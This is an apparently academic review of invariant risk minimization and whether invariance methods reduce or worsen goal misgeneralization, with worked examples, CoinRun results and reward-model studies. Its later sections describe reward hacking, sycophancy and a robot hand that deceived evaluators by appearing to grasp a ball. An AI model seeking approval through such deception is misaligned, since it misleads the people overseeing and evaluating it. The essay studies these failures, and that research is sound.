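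In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the training environments and in new ones. The causal models' accuracy also dropped at least as much in absolute terms between environments, though it should have dropped less if causal features were the key to performing well in new environments. Methods designed to find causal or invariant predictors, including IRM, did no better than ordinary models trained on the hand-picked causal features.

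The result is consistent with the theory, which concerns the worst case over all valid interventions. As in the three-variable example, using effects as well as causes usually improves predictions while the effects keep their relation to the target. This may be true of survey or hospital data from different regions, since the symptoms of an illness or the consequences of unemployment need not change much from one place to another. Discarding the effects then reduces accuracy to protect against a change that doesn't happen.

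The recorded causes are also incomplete. A column that is not a cause can carry information about unmeasured causes, and a model restricted to the known causes loses that information. Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassified columns could explain their findings and found the results stable, but reclassifying columns cannot add causes missing from the data.

Defenders of invariance can therefore reply, along the lines of Salaudeen and colleagues, that the test environments lacked the shift that causal predictors protect against. But they must then accept that, across 16 tasks chosen for their practical relevance, this protection was not worth giving up useful features, so a developer needs a specific reason to expect a harmful shift before doing so.

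### Retraining only the last layer

The other challenge concerns what ERM gets wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network trained by ERM often learns the right features along with the spurious ones, and only weights them badly. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
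2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which is a linear classifier on the learned features.
3. Retrain that layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, such as equal numbers of water birds on water and on land.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a task of recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Both results were close to those of methods that train the entire network to improve accuracy on the worst group. The frozen layers must therefore already have contained the information about birds and hair.

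In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks trained either by ERM or by specialized methods. They found that ERM's features were highly competitive with those from the specialized methods. The network's architecture and its earlier training on other data had a large effect on feature quality. This undercuts the idea that an invariance method must shape the whole representation, as IRM was originally meant to do.

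However, last-layer retraining requires knowing the spurious feature, or at least having data in which that feature is not correlated with the label. To balance Colored MNIST, for example, a developer would need to record each digit's colour and know that colour is the problem. IRM requires only a record of which environment each picture came from. Where balanced data are available, retraining the last layer is simpler and has a clearer record of success.

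In their text experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues applied IRM only to the last layer. They kept a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, frozen and trained a linear classifier on its 768 features, so ERM and IRM used the same features. When a label-based shortcut in the book reviews was reversed, ERM's classifier was right 11.7% of the time and IRM's 67.2%. The useful information was therefore present in both cases, and the penalty changed how the classifier weighted it. A linear classifier is also far less able than a full network to satisfy the penalty by fitting peculiarities of the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues leave to future work whether the gains survive when training adjusts the entire language model.

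## The argument that invariance reduces goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that stay capable in new conditions but pursue something other than what their training rewarded. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, differs from a loss of competence, in which the agent gets stuck or runs into obstacles. It also differs from a badly chosen reward function, on which an agent can score well while behaving in an unwanted way. A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward function that trained it.

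To separate goal misgeneralization from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One averages over the reward functions $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the other over fixed policies $d$ that pursue nothing in particular:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

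Here $\eta$ is the prior weight of each reward function or policy. An agent misgeneralizes if its reward in the new conditions is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is on average the larger of the two. In a small grid world, this test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path on which the agent got lost after its starting point changed. The test is hard to apply to larger problems because it requires a prior over every goal an agent might have.

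### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, apparently because it had learned to move right.

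The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more randomization reduced it further. The original training levels already varied widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases, so the actor and the critic had learned different proxies.

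Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to produce robust capabilities, and some proxy must be correlated with the intended goal in training but not in the new conditions. Even then, the agent may learn the intended goal. They expect it to learn the proxy instead if the proxy is simpler to detect than the goal or provides more frequent feedback.

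### The argument and an example

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The system pursues the wrong goal because it relies on a proxy.
2. The proxy's link to the reward differs between training environments, while the intended goal's link stays the same.
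3. The developers know which environment each training example came from.
4. An invariance penalty makes the system drop the proxy.
5. What remains is the intended goal.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which has a coin behind it. A glint under one of the doors marks the correct door 80% of the time in both training environments. An arrow on the floor points to the correct door 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. The two cues' errors are independent, the coin is equally often behind each door, and the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. At deployment, the glint is still right 80% of the time, but the arrow is right only 10% of the time.

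In the pooled training data, the cues disagree in 29% of cases: the arrow alone is right in 17%, and the glint alone in 12%. The most accurate rule therefore follows the arrow when the cues disagree. When they agree, they give the same answer, so the ERM rule is to follow the arrow every time.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: follow the arrow | 80% | 90% | 10% |
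| Full IRM: follow the glint | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Full IRM rejects the arrow because the door it points to hides the coin 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. It also rejects using both cues, because when they disagree, the arrow is right 50% of the time in the first environment and 69% in the second. It accepts the glint alone, which is equally reliable in both environments.

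The practical version, IRMv1, also gives the right answer here if data is unlimited, the loss is squared error and the penalty weight is large enough. Kamath and colleagues found non-invariant rules, but these arise only when the stable cue is right more than about 85% of the time or less than 15%.

This example is constructed so that all five premises hold. IRM still lowers accuracy in the second environment by ten points, and it improves accuracy at deployment only if the arrow's reliability there falls below 80%, the lower of its two training values.

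### Whether removing a proxy corrects the goal

An agent that follows the arrow might be pursuing arrows, or it might be pursuing coins with a mistaken belief about where they are. Its behaviour is the same in either case. IRM acts on a model's predictions, so the argument also needs the assumption that better predictions lead to better goals. CoinRun suggests that this assumption can fail. An invariance penalty on the critic alone could teach it to value the coin while the actor still moves right.

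Sometimes the proxy is a cause of the reward. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys and spends them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test time, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A method that keeps only the causes of reward would still keep this proxy, because a chest won't open without a key. The stable relation is between future reward and the combination of keys held and chests left. An invariance method would have to find that combination, which would require environments with different ratios of keys to chests.

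### Whether the training environments differ in the right way

The original CoinRun training does not satisfy the second premise. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both predicted the reward perfectly. Dividing these levels into environments by scenery or difficulty would not help, since either cue would be optimal in all of them.

When some coins are placed randomly, the premise can hold, but ordinary training then also favors the right goal. Touching the coin always gives the reward, so a predictor based on the coin has a lower loss than one based on the end of the level. In the two-door example, by contrast, the intended cue, the glint, is wrong 20% of the time, and ERM follows the arrow even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. ERM would follow the glint too if it were always right.

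The case for IRM is therefore clearest when the intended cue is noisy. When that cue is exact but the proxy rarely fails in training, the few failures contribute little to the average loss. A strong invariance penalty could still help by giving those failures more weight. Suppose a proxy is always right in one environment and right 98% of the time in another. Under the squared error that Kamath and colleagues used, the best rule based on this proxy has a total risk of about 0.04, while its IRMv1 penalty at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ is about 7.7. But a developer who knows which environment contains the exceptions could simply train on more of them.

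In other cases, features that come apart at deployment always occur together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralization, but colour and shape were equally reliable throughout training. An invariance penalty would not favour one over the other, so removing every unstable cue does not guarantee that only the intended goal remains.

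### More data without environment labels

Collecting more data may not remove the need for labels, even if the data covers every condition. For example, people in shorts often buy ice cream because both are more common in sunny weather. Suppose they buy it on 90% of sunny days and 20% of dull ones, and a model has data on their clothes but not the weather. In a town where 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, a person in shorts buys ice cream 76% of the time. In a town where 30% of those days are sunny, the figure is 41%.

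A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns learns the average, 58.5%, which is wrong for each. More data from the same towns only makes this estimate more precise. Adding data from a third town shifts the average, but the new average is right for that town only if its weather matches that of all the data combined. The core of this argument comes from the REx paper, and it applies to models of any size as long as the weather remains hidden.

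Recording the town would allow a separate estimate for each town, but it would not help IRM. Shorts fail the invariance test, and so does the constant prediction, because total ice-cream sales also depend on the weather. The example gives a good reason to keep environment labels, but little reason to expect an invariant predictor.

The example matters more once a model starts to act. A model that predicts ice cream sales from how many people wear shorts does reasonably well in familiar towns. If it were asked how to sell more ice cream, it might recommend handing out shorts, which would break the correlation it relies on. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text and then used as an agent could likewise create conditions that its training data lack. If a spurious feature like shorts is part of how it represents its goal, that goal could misgeneralize.

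Large models may escape this problem for several reasons. The surrounding text may mention sunscreen or crowded beaches, from which a network can infer the weather. Training data also includes many discussions of cause and effect, including explanations of why correlation is not causation. As data about shorts, ice cream and sunshine accumulate, the true causal structure may become the simplest way to summarize them. The results on last-layer retraining also suggest that a network can contain the right features even when its predictions rely on the wrong ones.

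These replies are plausible but unproven. It may be possible to infer a hidden variable from fixed data but not to confirm that it is the right one. A model that can explain a causal relation may still not use it when choosing actions. Further training on new data might stop the model from relying on the old spurious correlation, or it might only replace that correlation with a new one.

Invariance methods are not an obvious alternative for such models, because someone has to divide the text into environments. It could be divided by web address, but nobody knows whether the proxies that matter for safety change from site to site. The experiments in the previous section also give little reason to expect a gain unless the environments expose a specific shortcut.

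### Invariance in reinforcement learning

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies the IRM constraint to policies. It looks for a representation on which one rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. Its algorithm adapts the game of Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, giving each environment a policy instead of a classifier.

In one experiment, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each key colour was a separate environment. The agent trained with red and green keys and was tested with grey ones. Both the invariant method and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, earned an average reward of 0.94 in training. With grey keys, the invariant method earned 0.85 and PPO 0.80. This difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, because PPO's results varied widely between its ten runs.

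The other experiments support the same conclusion. In a simulated control task with 1,000 distracting inputs and ten training environments, the basic invariant method had an average cost of 43 in new environments, compared with 69 for ordinary gradient descent, 51 for a stronger baseline, and 32 for the best possible controller. In another simulation, a robot learned to open doors with little or no hinge friction. At the highest friction tested, the invariant method succeeded 81% of the time and PPO 78%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The strategies differed more clearly, as the invariant method learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while PPO learned to push with the outside of the hook in three.

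These experiments concern competence more than goals. An agent that can't open the door because it doesn't recognize a grey key has not switched to a different goal. The same applies to work by Raileanu and Fergus (2021), who, according to Lyle, used invariance across environments to improve performance on new levels of Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun. A test of the argument about goals would put two attractive targets in each level and vary how often they coincide across environments.

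Two further papers extend the idea to other kinds of policy. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) uses a simulation to compare a policy that uses one invariant input with one that also uses a non-invariant input. Only the first policy's worst-case shortfall from the optimum had an upper bound in unseen environments. The experimenters knew in advance which input was invariant, so the simulation supports the claim that invariance leads to robustness but does not test whether the invariant input can be found. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) adapts IRMv1 to agents that learn by copying an expert, replacing the usual risk with the imitation error.

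### Invariance in preference training

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, add an invariance term to the last of these steps. Their method alternates between two tasks:

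1. Divide the model's answers into two groups whose average returns differ as much as possible.
2. Train the language model for a high overall return, minus a penalty on the variance of the returns between the groups.

The method also adjusts a second penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point. It weakens this penalty for the harder group to allow more exploration.

With GPT-4 as judge, the method beat standard PPO with a fixed penalty on 40.4% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and lost on 25.9%. Without the group term, it won on 31.1% and lost on 30.1%. The method also did well on prompts and news articles from sources outside the training data.

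Despite its name, the method does not impose IRM's condition. It encourages equal returns across groups, as REx encourages equal risks, and equalizing risks can favour an effect over a cause. The inferred groups separated easy examples from difficult ones, and there was no sign that a proxy was more reliable in one group than in the other. The reward model also stayed fixed, so equalizing returns would not correct any tendency to overvalue long or flattering answers. The results are evidence of more even performance across prompts, but they do not show that the method removed a proxy goal.

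### Causal reward models

When a reward model relies on a proxy, the language model receives a wrong reward and may pursue it faithfully. An invariance penalty belongs in the training of the reward model, because the reward model learned the unreliable cue.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that makes the reward model's scores independent of a chosen spurious factor, such as answer length. The unconditional version compares scores across all answers with different values of the factor. The conditional version makes this comparison separately for the answers people preferred and those they rejected. Both versions match distributions, like the domain-adversarial methods described earlier, and do not use IRM's test of a shared best classifier.

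To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in every answer |
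|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a planted habit. It is less informative about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, because the user's suggestion in the prompt template was always correct and agreeing with it was therefore accurate.

The conditional penalty reduced bias on two review datasets but raised accuracy on only one. Accuracy rose on restaurant reviews in which every positive example mentioned food. On film reviews with a similar planted link, average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 59%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on the film reviews to 88% but removed less of the bias.

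The developer has to name the spurious factor in advance and measure it in every answer, because the method does not discover which cue is the proxy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the "true" causal relationship means what the user believes to be true. The method's advantage over IRM is that it does not require the factor's reliability to vary between training environments.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that is meant to work without anyone naming the factor. It splits the language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, labelled causal and non-causal. The reward depends only on the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part carries. A second network learns to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while training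 removes the information that makes this prediction possible.

They tested it by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in both. The table shows how often the preferred answer was picked correctly in test data from the same source as the training data, and how much lower this accuracy was than after training on the original data.

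| Reward model | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | 11.4 points |
| Information limit only (InfoRM) | 66.8% | 4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 1.7 points |

It is not clear why the method should classify the phrase as non-causal. The phrase predicts preferences in the training data, and the second network is trained to remove predictive information from the non-causal part. Nothing in the training objective distinguishes a phrase that predicts preferences from a real quality that does so. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data are not enough to make this distinction in general, so the result presumably depends on some feature of the network or of the planted phrase. The information limit alone accounts for most of the improvement.

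Robustness to a planted phrase is also weak evidence that a reward model will hold up when a language model optimizes against it. On mathematics problems, training with InfoRM's rewards lowered the share of correct final answers from 66.9% to 48.0%, and the predicted rewards diverged from the true scores. CausalRM raised the share to 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model. This is encouraging for CausalRM, but it cannot show that the part labelled causal contains the causes.

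### Choosing the training levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, address the same failure by changing which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the return it gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest worst-case regret:

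$$\min_\pi \max_{\Lambda}\, \big[V^*(\Lambda) - V(\pi; \Lambda)\big]$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels, $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the policy's average return, and $V^*(\Lambda)$ is the highest return any policy can get. In practice, an adversary searches for levels with high regret and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores a coin and runs to the end of the level, the adversary can increase regret by choosing levels where the coin is not at the end.

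Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can cause a substantial loss on the true goal. They prove two results about near-optimal policies, meaning those within $\varepsilon$ of optimal when returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under ordinary training, if distinguishing levels make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, some near-optimal policy fully pursues the proxy at deployment. Under minimax regret training, every near-optimal policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on the true goal, for any mixture of the available levels at deployment.

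The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of the keys and chests game. Ordinary training misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of all levels in the first and third games and about 1% in the second, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The most capable adversary, which could edit levels and knew the best possible return on each one, prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

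Real adversaries have to estimate the best possible return, for example from the highest return that the agent has achieved on the level. This worked poorly in the keys and chests game. The agent rarely did well on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate for those levels was too low and the adversary missed them. With this estimator, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

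Unlike IRM, minimax regret needs no environment labels, but it assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. A simulator can often supply such levels for a game, but some situations are too rare or dangerous to create. The reward function may also be wrong in the unusual cases that the adversary looks for.

In the two-door example, following the arrow has zero regret in both training environments, since no rule does better than 80% in the first or 90% in the second. Minimax regret over these two environments therefore selects the arrow, as ERM does. If the adversary can also create the third environment, where the arrow is right 10% of the time, the best rule there is to do the opposite of what the arrow indicates. That rule is right 90% of the time, so following the arrow has a regret of 80 points. Following the glint never has a regret above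 ten points, so minimax regret now selects it. IRM reaches the same rule without seeing the third environment, by using the labels to compare the arrow's reliability in the first two.

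## The argument that invariance makes goal misgeneralization worse

In the two-door example, invariance helped because the cue that varied between environments happened to be the proxy. If the intended cue varies instead, the same penalty removes it and keeps the proxy. The most stable predictor of a human judgement may also be whatever pleases the judge, and robustness may keep an agent competent in new environments where it no longer pursues the intended goal. No one seems to have published the whole argument or measured the harm in an experiment, so much of it is inferred from results on related questions.

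### A proxy that training held constant

Suppose the glint, the intended cue, is right 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, while the arrow is right 80% of the time in both. The cues' errors are still independent, and the agent still cannot tell which environment it is in. At deployment, the glint stays at its training average of 85% and the arrow falls to 10%.

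The training data are the same as in the earlier version but with the cues swapped, so the results swap too. ERM now relies on the glint. Full IRM rejects the glint, whether alone or combined with the arrow, and uses only the arrow.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: follow the glint | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Full IRM: follow the arrow | 80% | 80% | 10% |

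ERM chooses well at deployment, but the arrow still distorts its confidence. When the cues point to the same door, ERM assigns a 96% probability to the coin being there, but at deployment the coin is there only 39% of the time.

A method that uses only the training data and the environment labels cannot succeed in both versions unless it already favours one kind of cue. IRM relies on the more stable cue, so using it assumes that intended cues are more stable than proxies.

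Tuning the penalty weight $\lambda$ does not avoid the bet. With unlimited data and half the squared error as the loss, when the cues disagree, IRMv1 follows the glint if $\lambda$ is below about 24 and the arrow if it is above. In the earlier version, IRMv1 starts to help at the same threshold. Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out training data leads to a small value in both versions, because the more variable cue is right 85% of the time on average and the stable one 80%. A small $\lambda$ prevents the harm in this version, but it also prevents the benefit in the earlier one.

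The obvious objection is that an intended goal should have a stable relation to the reward. In CoinRun, for example, no invariance test can reject the coin. The penalty also doesn't affect the choice between two noisy cues that are each right 80% of the time in every environment, because the best rule that uses both is then invariant, and IRM agrees with ERM. The penalty can do harm only if the intended cue is noisy, and noisier in some environments than in others. This could happen if fog hides the goal more often in some places, or if some human judges are more careful than others.

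The proxy's stability in training does not guarantee its stability elsewhere, because nobody can verify invariance across all environments without assumptions, as *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

#### Comment length as a stable cue

The closest measured case is in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), in which Adragna, Creager and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize toxic online comments. Guessing that a comment was toxic if it was about a particular group, such as Muslims, and non-toxic otherwise would have been right 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. IRM's test accuracy was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than ERM's for three of the four groups, and about the same for the fourth, neurodiverse people.

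The researchers then asked what IRM was using. They represented each comment by its word vectors, lists of numbers that encode the words' meanings. One version added the vectors up, so longer comments tended to have larger totals, and the other averaged them, which removes most of the information about length. They also told both models whether the comment was about the group.

| Comment representation | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, test | IRM, test |
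|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

Without information about length, IRM did no better than guessing, even in training. Adragna and colleagues conclude that IRM had relied on comment length, which is stable across their environments but clearly not a cause of toxicity. They warn that the classifier would probably do worse on Twitter, which limits length.

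The conclusion is plausible but not certain. The average of the word vectors still indicates which words a comment contains, and insults should predict toxicity to some extent in every environment. The model could also have scored exactly 50% because a strong penalty pushed it to the useless zero rule, as happened in some of Kamath and colleagues' examples.

If Adragna and colleagues are right, their experiment confirms that an invariance penalty can lead a model to rely on a stable cue that nobody intended. It does not confirm that this makes goal misgeneralization worse, because comment length still helped predict toxicity in the test and IRM mostly beat ERM. Measuring that harm would require a test in which length no longer predicts toxicity but the cues ERM relies on still do.

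### Approval as the invariant cue

When labels come from people, there is a more specific reason to expect a stable proxy. In their survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) observe that human feedback cannot distinguish a system that does what people want from one that seeks "human thumbs-ups", since both do perfectly in training. The second system may deceive its evaluators when that earns more approval. Their example is a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. The human evaluator approved because the hand appeared to be holding the ball.

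The survey also lists IRM among the methods that might help with distribution shift, and does not suggest that it could favour approval-seeking. The claim that it could is an inference from how IRM works. The evaluator sees only the picture, so the appearance of a grasp directly causes approval, and a real grasp affects approval only through the picture. A method that succeeded in finding the direct causes of the label (here, approval) would therefore rely on appearance.

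For example, suppose half of the hand's attempts are real grasps, which always look like grasps. Misses look like grasps 40% of the time from one camera and 10% from another, and evaluators approve only the attempts that look like grasps. With the two cameras as environments, a real grasp is not an invariant cue, because evaluators approve 40% of the misses in one environment and 10% in the other. The appearance of a grasp predicts approval perfectly in both.

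However, ERM would also choose appearance here, because no other cue predicts approval as well. The example gives a reason to doubt that IRM would fix the problem, but not to think that IRM would make it worse. IRM does worse than ERM only if ERM would have given some weight to real quality, for instance because the reward model detects appearance imperfectly.

IRM still fails when better labels are added. Suppose a touch sensor in the hand provides the labels in a third environment, which uses the first camera. Appearance now fails the invariance test, because only 71% of the attempts that look like grasps are real grasps. Whether the grasp is real also fails, because evaluators labeled some misses as successes in the first two environments, and the sensor never does. Even a constant prediction fails, because the share of positive labels differs across the three environments (70%, 55% and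 50%). The sensor changes the equation that produces the label, which Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of a valid intervention rules out. A developer with such a sensor should train on its labels and discard the evaluators' labels.

Ordinary training might do better than training for invariance with some language models. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, list InstructGPT, a model trained from human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, as a system that gives informative answers even when they are harmful. Its developers guessed that some labellers would have scored such answers highly and others low. If each labeller is treated as an environment, the value of informative answers may look stable while the penalty for harmful ones varies. A reward model trained by ERM would learn the average penalty, but one trained for invariance might ignore the harm.

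This is also an inference, and it depends on the details. If the reward model ignores harm, its score for informative answers is invariant only if all the labellers approve of such answers equally often on average. Harmful requests are also rare in most data, so the labellers' disagreement may barely affect the IRMv1 penalty, which averages over all examples.

### Useful features whose meaning depends on context

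The labellers' disagreement is an instance of a wider problem. A feature can cause the label and still affect it differently in each environment. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues study what IRM does with such features in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023). They give the example of words whose connotations differ between communities.

Their basic model extends the three-variable example:

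$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + c_e X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 \leftarrow Y + N_3$$

Here $c_e$ is 1 in some environments and $-1$ in others. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both causes of $Y$, but the only invariant predictor that uses any of the inputs is $\hat{Y} = X_1$. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and $N_Y$ all have variance 1, this predictor has a mean squared error of 2. A predictor that is also given $c_e$ can use $X_2$ and reduce the error to 1.

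In this example ERM also gives $X_2$ no weight, because the positive and negative effects of $X_2$ cancel in the pooled data. The methods differ if $c_e$ is 0 in half of the environments and 1 in the other half. Without $X_3$, ERM then gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.5 and has an average error of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the invariant rule. An appendix to *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* reports a simulation with four environments of this kind, in which IRM suppressed the varying cause.

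Choraria and colleagues propose requiring invariance only within a group of environments that resemble the one where the model will be used. One version of their method trains only on that group, while the other trains on all the data but applies the invariance penalty only within the group. They tested both versions on predicting house prices, with each decade of construction as an environment. The models were trained on houses built between 1910 and 1970 and tested on houses built between 1970 and 2010.

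| Method | Average squared error | Error in the worst test decade |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, all training decades | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM, 1930–1970 only | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM, all training decades | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Partial invariance, 1930–1970 only | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| Partial invariance, penalty on 1930–1970 only | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Full invariance did worse than ERM, as the theory predicts if tastes in houses change. Most of the improvement in average error came from dropping the two oldest decades, which helped ERM almost as much. The partial penalty made a clearer difference in the worst decade. In labelling technical terms in scientific papers, accuracy was 80.0% for ERM, 79.5% for IRM and 81.2% for the better version of partial invariance, with standard deviations of around one point. Choraria and colleagues note that ERM would probably beat both IRM and partial invariance in their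 simplest theoretical setting, where all the inputs are causes.

None of these experiments involves an agent or a goal. If the result carries over to agents, it matters for goals that depend on context. Long answers help with some questions and annoy people on others, while a confident tone may please people on every type of question. A strict invariance penalty across question types would then tend to remove length as a feature and keep confidence. Partial invariance could restore length, but the developer would have to know which training environments resemble deployment, and goal misgeneralization is most worrying when nobody knows this.

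### Competence that extends further than the goal

An invariance penalty could make an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal, even if it has no effect on which goal the agent learns. Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose competence made the outcome worse. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following this bot as its reward became more and more negative, even though it could observe the reward.

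When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck and achieved nothing. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns a reward of 0 or 1 in this world, so the stuck agent lost much less than the one that competently followed the wrong bot. If an invariance method had made the agent robust to upside-down views without changing its habit of following, it would have followed the wrong bot in upside-down worlds too.

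Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one risks only accidents. Agents trained on too little variety rarely pursue any goal capably in new environments, because they tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail there.

There is some evidence that invariance methods improve competence. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) tested a rule called the AND-mask, which allows only those changes to a network's parameters that are consistent across the training environments. The mask reduced errors on new levels in a network trained to copy a strong CoinRun player. The experiment did not test whether the network was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Sonar and colleagues' experiments also showed modest gains in competence but did not test for a change of goal.

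But the argument applies to anything that makes an agent more robust, including a larger network or more data. Suppose half of all agents learn the wrong goal, and an invariance method raises the share that act competently in new conditions from 60% to 90% in both groups. The share of all agents that competently pursue the wrong goal then rises from 30% to 45%, and so does the share that competently pursue the right one. This is a net loss only if the harm from a wrong goal exceeds the benefit from a right one.

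More varied training can also make an agent both more competent and more likely to pursue the intended goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen worlds without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. The extra variety corrected the goal because it included situations where shields were useless. Langosco and colleagues likewise conclude from CoinRun that preventing goal misgeneralization requires "diversity of a different sort".

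One response is to apply the penalty to what the agent values, which addresses the goal more directly than a penalty on actions does. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) uses a causal invariance penalty when inferring a reward function from examples of behaviour. The researchers tested the inferred rewards by training new policies on them in simulated robots with altered physics. However, altering the physics does not necessarily separate a proxy from the goal, so the test does not show whether the penalty removes a proxy that all the demonstrations share.

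*Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization*, a proposal for learning causal models of human preferences, concedes several of these points: no method can separate perfectly correlated features, an agent may learn what people prefer without pursuing it, and the research could advance capabilities more than safety. As a partial remedy, the agent could ask people for demonstrations in settings designed to break the correlations between features.

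### Adding environments in which proxy and goal part

Training in such settings is the most direct reply to the worry about stable proxies, but it does not always help IRM. In the reversed two-door example, we can add a third training environment, equal in size to the others, in which the arrow is right 10% of the time and the glint 85%. The arrow now fails the invariance test, and the glint still fails because its reliability differs across the three environments (80%, 90% and 85%). The only invariant rule left is to guess, while ERM still follows the glint.

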